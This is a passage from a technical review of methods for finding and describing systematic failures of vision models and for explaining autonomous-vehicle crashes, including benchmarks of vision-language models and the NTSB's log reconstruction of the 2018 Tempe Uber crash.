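LADDER first translates the classifier's internal representation of each image into the shared embedding space of CLIP or a similar model. For one class at a time, it averages the vectors of the correctly classified images and subtracts the average of the misclassified ones. It then retrieves the captions whose vectors are closest to this difference (200 captions for everyday photographs). The language model GPT-4o receives the captions without the images and writes hypotheses about what the classifier relies on, with five test sentences for each. Finally, LADDER scores every image by its similarity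 to the test sentences. If the low-scoring images have an error rate at least 10% above that of the whole class, they form an error slice.

The method found the weakness that had motivated Domino. Accuracy on collapsed lungs was about 98% for patients with a chest drain and 31% for those without. On a set of bird photographs, the classifier recognised 97.3% of flying waterbirds but only 68.6% of those not flying.

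Ghosh and colleagues also built a test that separate tags could not solve. They pasted a yellow box and a red box onto photographs of birds. The yellow box was to the left of the red one in 95% of the training images of one class, while the positions were random in the other class. A tagging model can detect both boxes, but they appear in every image. GPT-4o, using detailed captions, listed "relative positioning of red and yellow box" first among its five hypotheses. The other four included small birds and birds on branches, so the hypotheses still needed checking.

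LADDER checks its hypotheses using similarity in the shared embedding space. CLIP-style models are unreliable on spatial relations, so the language model can propose a hypothesis about left and right that the similarity scores cannot reliably test. The hypotheses also come from comparing correct and incorrect cases, so testing them on the same images would partly confirm what the captions had already shown. A developer who wants to support an association claim should run the final comparison on images that were not used to propose the hypotheses.

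The method also depends on what the text mentions. On chest X-rays, LADDER did better with radiologists' real reports than with model-generated ones. In another experiment, the team replaced the captions with patients' records. The language model proposed age as a factor in detecting breast cancer, and accuracy was 19.5% higher for patients aged 70 or over than for the rest. The records contain each patient's age, so this test did not need a vision-language model to mark where the hypothesis applied. A vehicle's logs could supply its speed or the time of day in the same way.

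### Why separate tags lose the bicycle hidden by a person

"A bicycle partly hidden by a person" translates naturally into the tags "bicycle", "partly hidden" and "person present". All three fit the intended images, but they also fit an image of a bicycle partly hidden by a parked car while a pedestrian waits across the street, because the tags do not record what is hiding the bicycle.

This can hide a real weakness. In the earlier example of 1,000 bicycles, the detector missed 80 of the 200 that were partly hidden by a person and 80 of the other 800. Suppose that 300 of those 800 are partly hidden by something else while a person is elsewhere in the picture, and that the detector misses 30 of them. The three tags then select 500 bicycles, of which the detector missed 110, or 22%. This is only six percentage points above the overall miss rate of 16%, so with a margin of ten points the tags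 do not define an error slice, even though the detector missed 40% of the bicycles partly hidden by a person.

An attribute for "what hides the object", with tags such as "person", "car" and "tree", would solve this particular problem, because "bicycle" and "hidden by a person" would then select the right images. But somebody has to think of that attribute before the tagging starts, and every new kind of relation needs another one. Whole sentences can state the relation directly in the test, though the vision-language model must then be able to recognise it in an image.

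### How GH-ESD proposes and scores a sentence

Zhang and colleagues designed GH-ESD, first published in December 2025 as SliceLens, to test whole sentences about individual objects. It gets its hypotheses in two ways.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generates the knowledge-driven hypotheses from only a short description of the task. For bicycle detection, it lists reasons a detector might fail and produces phrases such as "bicycle lying on the ground" and "bicycle at night". It also names broader attributes, such as bicycle occlusion, whose values need to be filled in from the data.

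Data-driven hypotheses supply those details. A vision-language model describes particular regions in a sample of the images, focusing on the attribute. The language model then extracts the values that occur, such as "by a car" and "by a person", removes duplicates, and writes a phrase for each, such as "bicycle obscured by a car". This step resembles tagging, but it keeps the relation between the two objects in one phrase.

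On the team's benchmark, the knowledge-driven hypotheses alone scored 0.62, the data-driven ones alone 0.21, and the two together 0.73. Most of the result therefore came from the language model's prior knowledge of photographs of common objects. That knowledge may cover less about the typical failures of a new lidar or an unusual camera, in which case the method would have to rely more on data-driven hypotheses.

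The next step is to decide which objects each phrase describes. GH-ESD gives a smaller vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image, the coordinates of a region and the phrase q, and asks whether the region r matches. It doesn't use the answer itself. Before choosing a word, the model assigns every candidate word a raw score z, called a logit, and GH-ESD converts the scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

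P(yes | q, r) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If "yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "no" has 0.5, the matching score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82. The score measures how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no". Although it is written as a probability, it does not guarantee that 82% of objects with that score fit the phrase.

Zhang and colleagues tried asking the model to state a number, or to choose between "yes", "no" and "not sure". These methods scored 0.23 and 0.18 on part of the benchmark, compared with 0.47 for the formula. They explain that the stated numbers were unstable and that fixed categories don't distinguish clear matches from doubtful ones. They also compared models on a set of everyday photographs. SigLIP, an embedding model similar to CLIP, processed 1,000 images in a tenth of a second and reached a precision of 0.51. Qwen took 10 seconds and reached 0.69, while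 GPT-4o took five minutes and reached 0.71.

Matching a phrase to a region instead of the whole image also helped. For "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the ten best matches were correct when the model matched the phrase to individual faces, compared with six when it used whole images.

### Does the error rate rise with the matching score?

Most methods set a threshold on the matching score, treat everything above it as the slice and compute one error rate. Because the matches can be wrong, *SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether errors increase with the score. If being hidden behind a person is associated with missed bicycles, the detector should miss more bicycles as the vision-language model's confidence that a person is in front increases.

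The test fits a straight line to error rate against matching score, first for all objects above a low score, then for those above a higher one, and so on. It keeps the steepest upward slope of these fits. If this slope exceeds a set threshold, the phrase counts as describing an error slice. "Bicycle obscured by a person" passed, but "bicycle at night" failed because the detector made fewer errors on the bicycles that matched it better.

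However, a falling line is not conclusive. The vision-language model may also fail to recognize a bicycle in the darkest photographs, and so give low scores to exactly the photographs where the detector misses it. The phrase would then fail the test even though darkness does make detection harder.

The more serious problem is that a single steep stretch is enough to pass the steepest-slope test, although Zhang and colleagues describe an error slice as one whose error rate increases steadily with the score. In the following invented example, each column contains 50 objects.

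| Matching score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share missed | 30% | 20% | 16% | 10% | 22% |

A line through all five points has a slope of −0.26. A line through the last four is flat, and the slope rises to 0.3 through the last three and 1.2 through the last two. If the test allows a two-point window, it records 1.2. That is close to the 1.32 the team found for partly hidden faces, a genuine error slice, but it depends on the last column having 11 misses instead of 5. The objects that fit the phrase best are missed only slightly more often than the average of 19.6%. With several windows for each phrase and about a hundred phrases to test, some slopes like this will appear by chance.

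The team later added a version based on Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity increases with another. They also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries when testing many hypotheses. This version was about as good as the original at separating phrases that matched known error slices from those that did not, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78 compared with 0.77. The original test had beaten a simple error-rate threshold by an average of 3.7%. So the choice of test made little difference on this benchmark, but the benchmark contains far fewer stray errors than ordinary data.

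### The benchmark and its limits

The benchmark, now called GESD, contains just over 12,000 images from COCO, KITTI and a collection of faces. Zhang and colleagues ran several detectors and a segmentation model on the images, and experts used the failures to define 42 error slices, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours checking which objects belonged to each slice and correcting their outlines. The detection slices include 604 dumpsters mistaken for trucks, 249 missed people inside cars and 12 missed open suitcases.

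The main measure is precision at 10, which counts how many of the ten objects that best match a proposed description belong to a given expert slice. Ghosh and colleagues define each slice's score as the highest count from any proposed description. The table compares GH-ESD with HiBug2 on the detection slices.

| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slices proposed | 102 | 3,666 |
| Share of proposals that match an expert slice | 0.74 | 0.36 |
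| Share of expert slices that a proposal matches | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Precision at 20 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

SliceLens reported a much larger lead in precision at 10, 0.73 against 0.31, because it used the older HiBug for comparison. Against HiBug2, the lead shrank from 0.42 to 0.10. The measure counts only the best match for each expert slice, and HiBug2 had 36 times as many chances to find one, so the measure does not explain GH-ESD's lead. It also does not show how many useless proposals an engineer would have to read. About 27 of GH-ESD's 102 slices match nothing on the experts' list, compared with about 2,350 of HiBug2's.

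The second and third rows are less certain than they look. A language model, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether a proposal meant the same as an expert slice. A proposal that describes a real weakness still counts as wrong if the experts did not include that weakness. With 21 detection slices, the shares of 0.90 and 0.71 differ by only four slices (19 and 15).

A high precision at 10 does not show that the description is correct, either. For the expert slice of missed people inside cars, the best proposal was "out of focus person", and nine of its top ten matches belonged to the slice. For bicycles, the experts defined the slice as missed bicycles seen from the front or back while someone rides or pushes them. GH-ESD's best proposal was "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and eight of its top ten matches belonged to the slice. Both descriptions fit most of the same images, because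 a rider seen head-on covers much of a bicycle that already looks narrow. Either condition could explain the misses, so a developer who collected side views of bicycles behind pedestrians might be addressing the wrong one.

Proposing descriptions first has a smaller advantage when a classifier gives one answer for the whole image. On the Waterbirds dataset, where the background often indicates the class, Zhang and colleagues report a precision at 10 of 1.00 for both GH-ESD and Domino, and 0.86 for LADDER. On NICO++, a harder dataset with three strengths of misleading correlation, GH-ESD scored 0.64 to 0.69 and Domino scored 0.24 to 0.27. But ViG-FACTS, which groups images first and uses text to improve the groups, scored 0.60 to 0.67.

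GESD differs most from road data in that the team replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer for every object outside the expert slices. This removes labelling mistakes and doubtful cases, and it makes scoring easier because every remaining error belongs to a known slice. In the bicycle example, if "partly hidden by a person" were the only defined slice, the 80 misses among the other 800 bicycles would become correct detections. The miss rate would stay at 40% inside the slice and fall from 10% to 0% outside it.

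With those errors gone, an irrelevant phrase such as "bicycle beside a red car" is unlikely to pass the trend test, because only errors in the defined slice could produce a slope. On a developer's own data, scattered misses would produce slopes like the one in the invented example much more often. The replacement also deletes any real weakness that the experts overlooked, so the benchmark can't test whether a method finds new ones. All the methods were tested on the same cleaned data, so the ranking may well hold elsewhere, but a developer should not expect 0.73 on unfiltered recordings from a vehicle.

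## Describing a single failure from images and system logs

The methods covered so far describe patterns across many failures. After a crash or near miss, an engineer must explain a single event, and software can now draft that explanation. The facts it can accurately include depend on which records it receives.

| Record | A statement it can support |
|---|---|
| Camera clip | "A person pushed a bicycle across the road at night" |
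| The system's object list | "The system reported an unknown object 40 metres ahead" |
| Track history | "The object's label changed three times in one second" |
| Other sensors | "Radar registered the object before lidar did" |
| Vehicle actions | "The car began to brake 0.2 seconds before impact" |

A model that receives only the camera clip can describe the scene but not what the failed system computed. Suppose two cars record identical video of a cyclist and both hit the cyclist. The first car's detector missed the cyclist, while the second car's detector found the cyclist but its software wrongly predicted that the cyclist would stop. The model receives the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for explaining them differently. If it writes "the car failed to detect the cyclist", the explanation is correct only for the first car.

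### Explaining crashes and sorting the explanations

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Enhancing Robot Safety via MLLM-Based Semantic Interpretation of Failure Data*, present a system from Stanford that explains failures one at a time and then sorts the explanations into named failure modes. It has three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a sample of the last frames before a collision. The prompt tells it that the car collides, and asks it to describe the car's path and then briefly give the reason for the failure.
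2. A second model, o4-mini, reads all the reasons together and proposes failure modes, each with a name, keywords and an estimated frequency. It repeats this with differently worded prompts, and a final call merges the answers.
3. The same model assigns each reason to a failure mode or marks it as an outlier.

The team applied this to dashcam videos from the Nexar dataset. The largest failure modes were rear-end collisions from insufficient following distance (35%), right-of-way violations at intersections (25%) and unsafe lane changes (18%). Two smaller ones were "Visibility-Impaired Perception Failures" (7%) and "Pedestrian & Cyclist Detection Failures" (4%).

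The team used these videos as a stand-in because no large public collection of autonomous-vehicle failures exists. People were driving all of the cars, so there was no detector that could have failed to detect a pedestrian, but the group names still read like findings about a perception system. When the team used a different method to group and name the same explanations, two of the eight groups were called "Autonomous vehicle failures".

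To test whether the failure modes are useful, Gupta and colleagues gave the list to a model that predicts collisions from recent frames. On 200 new clips, the model caught 71.4% of the collisions with the list and 42.8% without it. The list also increased false alarms from 14.7% to 27.5% of the safe clips. The F1 score rose from 54.1% to 71.4%. The list therefore helps predict crashes, but this result does not show that the reason given for any particular crash was correct. The team acknowledges that the models can give plausible but wrong explanations or miss the true cause.

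In a second test, the system sorted 228 collisions of an indoor robot. It attributed 40–45% of them to thin objects, such as the legs of folding chairs, and 20–25% to plain surfaces, such as white cabinets. The team collected more training data around the listed hazards and retrained the robot, and its failure rate over 50 starting positions fell from 46% to 18%. The team did not compare it with a robot retrained on the same amount of data from other places, so some of the improvement may have come simply from having more data.

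### Training a model to name perception risks

Other researchers fine-tune a model, meaning they train an existing model further on examples of the task. *DriveSOTIF* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), the branch of vehicle safety that covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera.

They started from 1,114 images of difficult scenes, such as heavy rain, glare and an overturned car. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus wrote captions, 5,570 questions and ten answers to each question. GPT-4o then checked the results, and people reviewed them once. They used the examples to fine-tune several open models by adjusting a small set of added weights.

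The team scored answers to questions with BLEU-4, which measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with the reference answers. The score rose from 18.8 to 46.5 for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5, and from 25.6 to 46.4 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. For captions, the best model's score on CIDEr, a similar measure, rose from 0.18 to 0.54.

But the reference answers came from GPT-4V and Claude, so a model can raise its score just by learning to imitate their phrasing. One question asked which environmental factor made perception harder in a foggy scene. Before fine-tuning, the model answered that it was fog. Afterwards, it answered that it was heavy fog, which significantly reduces visibility. Both answers identify the same factor, but the second is closer to the reference, which also mentions reduced visibility.

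A harder case came from dashcam footage recorded in China. A child was hidden in a flattened box on the road with only part of one foot visible, and the human driver stopped in time. The fine-tuned model's output included boxes, a bicycle, a cluttered street and a warning of possible "failures to detect critical road users", but it did not identify the child. The warning would apply to almost any busy street, so it is weak evidence that the model recognised this hazard.

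The fine-tuned model receives an image and a question, but not the detections of the vehicle that took the image. An object detector's results were used only to write the training questions. The model's answers therefore describe what could go wrong for perception systems in general. Even if the vehicle had correctly detected every object in fog, the model would still describe the fog as a risk.

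### Judging whether a perception output is reasonable

Gilpin, in *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, starts from the perception system's output instead. A "reasonableness monitor" turns a label such as "adult pedestrian" into simple facts, adds related facts from a database of everyday knowledge, and applies rules to decide whether the output makes sense. One of the rules is

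(x is animate) and (x is near y) ⇒ (x moves to y) is reasonable.

A woman crossing the street satisfies this rule, but a fire hydrant doing so does not, because a hydrant is not animate. The monitor returns a judgement and a justification. For an adult pedestrian in the nuScenes driving dataset, 1.64 metres tall and about 0.6 metres wide, it classified the perception as reasonable. The justification was that adults are typically large people and are usually found walking on the street, and that the dimensions were about right.

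Separate monitors check the camera system, the lidar and the vehicle's motion. When the monitors disagree, another component weighs their reasons against a ranked list of goals, with passenger safety first, and recommends an action.

The justification improves on a caption because it lists the facts and rules that actually produced the judgement. But it explains the monitor's judgement, not why the detector chose its label. The monitor can also miss a false output that seems reasonable, such as an adult of normal size reported on a street that is actually empty, and it might reject a correct report that is very unusual, such as a child inside a flattened box.

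Gilpin gives no accuracy figures. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, tested a related method in the CARLA simulator. The method corrects a vision model's labels using rules about traffic lights and about how vehicles behave near obstacles. The rules were highly accurate on the frames they applied to, but the overall improvement depended heavily on the number of those frames.

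### Invented details and omissions

A caption can also be wrong about the scene itself. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) defines two measures of such errors. The hallucination rate is the share of object types named in a description that are absent from the scene, averaged over all images. The critical omission rate is the share of images whose description leaves out at least one type of safety-critical object, such as cyclists.

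Suppose a scene contains a car, a truck, a pedestrian and a cyclist, and the description mentions a car, a truck, a pedestrian and a traffic light. One of the four objects named, the traffic light, is invented, so the hallucination rate for this image is 25%. The image also counts as a critical omission because the description leaves out the cyclist. Both measures compare only kinds of object, so mentioning one cyclist when there are three does not count as an omission. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026), which tests three models on nuScenes images, therefore treats incorrect object counts as a third type of error.

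Video language models often make errors when describing unusual events. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 1,709 dashcam clips of collisions and other rare events, such as a driver losing control. Each model received 16 frames per clip. A language model marked an answer as correct only if it matched a human-checked description of the cause, the road users responsible and the timing. Its marks agreed almost perfectly with human marks on a sample of the answers.

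The table shows the results for the two strongest models.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the frames in detail | 31% | 30% |
| State what is unusual | 20% | 32% |
| State what is dangerous | 37% | 35% |
| Decide whether anything is unusual or dangerous, and explain | 47% | 40% |

In the last task, GPT-5 flagged something as unusual or dangerous in 98% of the clips, but its explanation was right in only 47%. Every clip shows an unusual event, so the 98% means little; a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Newer models from both developers may do better. The seven models fine-tuned for driving did much worse, with the best averaging 10%.

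Sampling the frames more densely around the event raised GPT-5's average only from 34% to 38% on 823 clips in which the event was short. Some answers described a scene fluently but left out the hazard. Others included vehicles that were not there or actions that never happened, and some described a collision as a near miss.

A model may also answer when the images do not contain the answer. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, asked each question twice, once with all the images needed to answer it and once with some of that evidence removed, such as the earlier frames that show whether a vehicle is moving. When evidence was missing, the right response was to decline to answer. The best of five models, Gemma-4-12B, still answered 30% of the questions that lacked evidence, and the others answered between 51%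 and 71%.

The results were worst for questions about motion. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of these questions correctly when it had the evidence, but the share that it also declined to answer without the evidence was only 1%. Incident descriptions often have to state whether a vehicle or pedestrian was moving, and a reader cannot tell from the wording whether the model inferred the answer from the images or guessed.

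Training can largely correct this problem, at least on similar questions. Nguyen and colleagues trained two models on matched questions with and without the evidence. Afterwards, Gemma answered 0.4% of the questions that lacked evidence and Qwen answered 1.7%. The training and test questions came from different scenes but the same dataset, so the models may answer without evidence more often when given footage from other cameras or open-ended questions about a crash.

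### Hindsight

In the Stanford system, the model receives the crash outcome before it generates an explanation. This makes it less likely to label the crash a near miss, but more likely to treat something in the frames as the cause. For example, a car might follow another at the same distance in two clips, with the car in front braking sharply only in the clip that ends in a crash. Given that outcome, the model may cite "insufficient following distance" as the cause, although the distance was the same in the clip without a crash.

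Other tests show that a prompt can change what a model reports. The Stanford system's list of failure modes nearly doubled false alarms on safe clips. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of errors in video models, describes RoadSocial, a driving benchmark that includes misleading questions about events such as collisions to test whether models report events that did not happen.

None of these tests isolates the effect of knowing the outcome. A direct test would give a model the same clip twice, once with a statement that a crash followed and once without, and compare the reasons it gives. It would also include near misses falsely described as crashes. If the model gave a cause for a collision that never happened, its explanations of real collisions would deserve less trust.

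### What the logs of the Tempe crash showed

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the automated system's records to reconstruct how the system had classified her. Radar produced the first label below, and lidar produced the others.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
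|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
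| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The system detected the woman well before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever her label changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, although they would have shown that she was moving across the road. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

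The car had enough time to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was travelling at about 20 metres per second and was 74 metres from the point of collision. With braking limited to 7 metres per second squared and increasing by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, it would have needed about 42 metres to stop. But at that moment the software predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane, a path that did not require the car to brake.

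The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed to delay emergency braking by one second so that a false alarm would not cause a violent manoeuvre. It was also designed not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid a crash within its limits, so after the delay it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The human operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

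No caption of the video could have shown this sequence of labels and predictions. In the recordings from the forward-facing cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, starting with her shoes. By then, the system had been tracking her for more than three seconds and had changed her label several times. Its radar and lidar had both detected her, but a captioner working from the video would probably conclude that the car failed to detect a pedestrian in the dark. The darkness in the video is also misleading, because investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found considerably better visibility.

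The two explanations also lead to different repairs. A developer who believed the caption might look for a better night camera. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and it removed the one-second delay before emergency braking. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber stated that the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because the sensor data were the same, this is evidence that the software determined the outcome. But the new version included other changes, so the rerun does not isolate the effect of keeping the earlier positions.

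The logs show that the lidar label switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, but not why. To find out, engineers would have to examine the classifier itself. If they asked a model to explain its own label, they would also have to test whether the explanation was faithful.

A reasonableness monitor might have caught the problem, but only if it checked the track history. The record at 2.5 seconds before impact contained a bicycle travelling along a traffic lane, which is ordinary, but it was unreasonable that the same object had been classified as a vehicle moments earlier. Gilpin used a simulated version of this crash as an example, and the generated explanation described the camera system as inconsistent and the lidar's claim as strong, whereas in the NTSB's log it was the lidar labels that kept changing.

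### Systems without an object list

The NTSB could reconstruct the crash because Uber's system stored a label and a predicted path for each object. An end-to-end network that turns images directly into driving commands does not produce these records. The indoor robot in the Stanford study is a small-scale example, with a network that takes in images, the robot's speed and a goal, and outputs acceleration commands.

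Gupta and colleagues' system explained one group of the robot's collisions by stating that the robot "treats large flat, light-colored walls or cabinets as free space". Earlier work, using manual inspection and a mathematical analysis, had also found that the robot failed near walls, which independently supports the link with walls. But the network does not output a map of free space, so its output cannot confirm that it treated the wall as free space. It might instead have detected the wall and turned too late.

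After a crash involving an end-to-end system, investigators may have the sensor recordings, the commands and the exact version of the network. With these, they can rerun the network to recover its internal activity, or change the images to see whether the commands change. The internal activity consists of large sets of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can train a second model to estimate from these numbers whether a pedestrian was present, but its estimates may be wrong. Even a correct estimate shows only that the information was available inside the network, not that the network used it to choose a command.

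Developers can add a written account. Manalu and colleagues note that leading commercial driving systems have begun to use video-language models to narrate their driving in real time. A separate model that receives only the video has the same limits as any other captioner. If an end-to-end system had been driving in Tempe, its commands would have shown that the car did not brake in time, but not whether the network had failed to detect the woman or had predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

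A developer can also train a driving network to output a list of objects alongside its commands. Investigators can compare this list with the video, and an empty list would suggest that the network missed the pedestrian. However, the network may compute the list and the commands partly separately, so an entry for "pedestrian" would not prove that the pedestrian influenced how the car drove.

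## Testing whether the model fails more often where the description applies

Some of the methods above group images partly by whether the model failed on them. The error rate in such a group will therefore be high, and it does not reliably predict the error rate on other images that match the group's description.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 bicycles, 100 of them in front of a shop window. The detector misses 160 of the 1,000, including 16 of the 100, so its error rate is 16% with or without a shop window. A method that favours errors could still return a group of 20 shop-window bicycles that includes 14 of those 16 misses. The description "bicycle in front of a shop window" would fit every image in the group, and the group's error rate would be 70%.

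Acting on a false description can waste time and money. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) imagine a developer who concludes from groups of dashcam photographs that a detector misses stop signs in snow. The company might then pay for more test drives in snowy regions or delay its launch there. If the detector actually finds stop signs just as well in snow, these measures are unnecessary, and retraining on snowy images could make it worse elsewhere.

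### The performance gap

Johnson and colleagues test a description by measuring its performance gap. If D is the set of all test images that contain the object, and Φ is the subset that matches the description, then

Gap = accuracy on D − accuracy on Φ.

They count a description as correct if the gap exceeds a margin τ, which they set at 0.2. This is the earlier definition of an error slice, written with accuracy instead of error. However, Φ must include the matching images on which the model succeeded. In the shop-window example, the gap is 54 percentage points (84% − 30%) if Φ contains only the 20 images in the group, but 0 (84% − 84%) if it contains all 100.

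Finding every matching image by hand takes too long, so the team drew a fresh sample for each description:

1. Rank all the images of the object by their CLIP similarity to the description.
2. Look through the 80 most similar images and keep the first 40 that really match.
3. Compare the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 images most similar to "a photo of" the object.

The people who checked the matches did not know how the model had performed on the images. They also wrote down what counted as a match. For "people feeding a giraffe", the image had to show a person, with food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. Some descriptions are too vague to check without such a rule; "stop signs far away from the camera" needs a minimum distance.

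The team searched the same test set that the groups had come from, so a sample could include some of the original images. A sample from new recordings would be a stricter test.

### How often people's descriptions were right

Johnson and colleagues used this check in a study with 15 computer science students who had some training in machine learning. The model classified photographs by the objects they contained, and the study covered airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. The team did not build any weaknesses into the model.

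Each student looked at 12 groups of 20 images and wrote one description of each group, which gave 180 descriptions. A third of the groups came from Domino and a third from PlaneSpot, which groups images by the tested model's internal activity and confidence. The rest were random samples of the model's errors, as a developer might see without a grouping tool. The students did not know which method had produced a group.

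The team checked the 136 of 180 descriptions for which it found at least 15 matching images, and 70 (51%) were correct. The share of correct descriptions was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, so the study does not establish that PlaneSpot helped.

The method of checking may also explain part of Domino's lead. Domino relies on CLIP, and the team also used CLIP to search for matching images, so the images found for Domino's descriptions may have resembled the original groups more closely. The statistical tests also treated the descriptions as independent, although each student wrote 12 of them.

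Both grouping methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, made the images easier to describe. On average, a student's description fitted about 13 of the 20 images in a group, compared with 9 of 20 random errors. But for these two methods, the number of images a description fitted had no significant link to whether it was correct (the rank correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from the two methods.

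Three students described each group, and they often disagreed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different ones for 30%. One group was clear enough that everyone described it as broccoli on pizza. A tool that outputs one description per group doesn't show whether other descriptions would fit equally well.

Several students wanted to see more images while writing, and one wanted to search the dataset to check how good a description was. The team suggests that tools should retrieve counter-evidence (images that match a description but on which the model succeeded), because people tend to look for cases that confirm what they already believe.

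### How the sample affects the result

The share of correct descriptions depended heavily on which images the team compared. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views of an object highest, and these are usually easy for the model. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 images most similar to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli images. If its accuracy on the images that match a description is 60%, that is 28 percentage points lower than the first figure but 2 points higher than the second.

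The team used the 100 similar images as the baseline because the matching images also came from a CLIP search and were probably skewed towards easy views in the same way. It then repeated the analysis twice. The first repeat compared the same matching images with every image of the object. The second also used every image of the object as the baseline, but changed the search to favour images that resembled the description more than they resembled a plain photograph of the object.

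| Share of descriptions judged correct | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Compared with every image of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Changed search as well | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The order of the three methods stayed the same, but the overall share ranged from 37% to 68%. In a small trial with five descriptions, the changed search found more true matches (75% of the retrieved images, up from 48%). The model was also less accurate on these matches (30%, compared with 47% for the original search). A reported gap therefore means little unless the developer states how the matching images were found and what they were compared with.

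One way to avoid sampling is to tag the whole dataset. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that does this for text. The user enters a condition, such as "Muslim", and the tool turns it into a yes-or-no question. In the version the team used to look for weaknesses, GPT-4 answers the question for eight examples, and a smaller language model uses these answered examples to tag every text in the dataset. For 6,000 online comments, the team estimated the cost at $1.69 per condition, compared with $432 for paid human annotators.

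The tags had an average F1 score of 72% against existing labels, but some of the apparent errors were mistakes in those labels. The team inspected 40 comments counted as wrongly tagged and judged that 24 of them did belong in the slice.

Models were significantly less accurate on seven of 26 slices with known membership than on the corresponding dataset as a whole. Using SemSlicer's tags instead of the known membership gave the same result for all seven, but also produced one false alarm, for comments about gay people in a test of hate-speech detection. The hate-speech model was right on 70.6% of the comments that really belonged to this slice, close to its average of 69.4%, but on only 63.8% of the comments that SemSlicer had tagged as belonging to it.

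Yang and colleagues also tried the tool with one researcher, who was studying how well language models' judgements match those of different groups of people. The researcher first asked for texts about gender, but many of the results merely contained words such as "she". After reading them, the researcher realised that the relevant condition was an imbalance of power, and the team ran the tool again. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that people may need to see what a description selects before they can state the condition they mean. By contrast, the students in the earlier study had to settle on a description from 20 images.

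### Correcting for wrong tags

If a vision-language model tags some images wrongly, the tagged images will include some that don't meet the condition. This usually makes a real difference in error rates look smaller.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* gives a formula to correct the error rate. Let a be the share of tagged cases that really meet the condition, and b the share of untagged cases that really don't. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the tagger's mistakes, then

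true error rate = [b × (error rate of tagged cases) − (1 − a) × (error rate of untagged cases)] / (a + b − 1).

As an invented example, suppose a model tags bicycles as "partly hidden". A hand check finds that the tagger is right on 70% of the tagged bicycles and 90% of the untagged ones. The detector misses 30% of the tagged bicycles and 12% of the untagged ones. The true miss rate for partly hidden bicycles is then

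(0.9 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.12) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.234 / 0.6 = 39%.

The same calculation for bicycles that are not hidden gives 9%. These figures reproduce the observed rates. About the tagged bicycles, 70% are hidden, so their rate is 0.7 × 39% + 0.3 × 9% = 30%. Only 10% of the untagged bicycles are hidden, so their rate is 0.1 × 39% + 0.9 × 9% = 12%.

The wrong tags had reduced a true difference of 30 percentage points to 18. In general, the observed difference equals the true one multiplied by a + b − 1, which is 0.6 here. When a + b − 1 is close to zero, the tags carry almost no information and dividing by it turns small chance differences into large ones, so the method discards the result.

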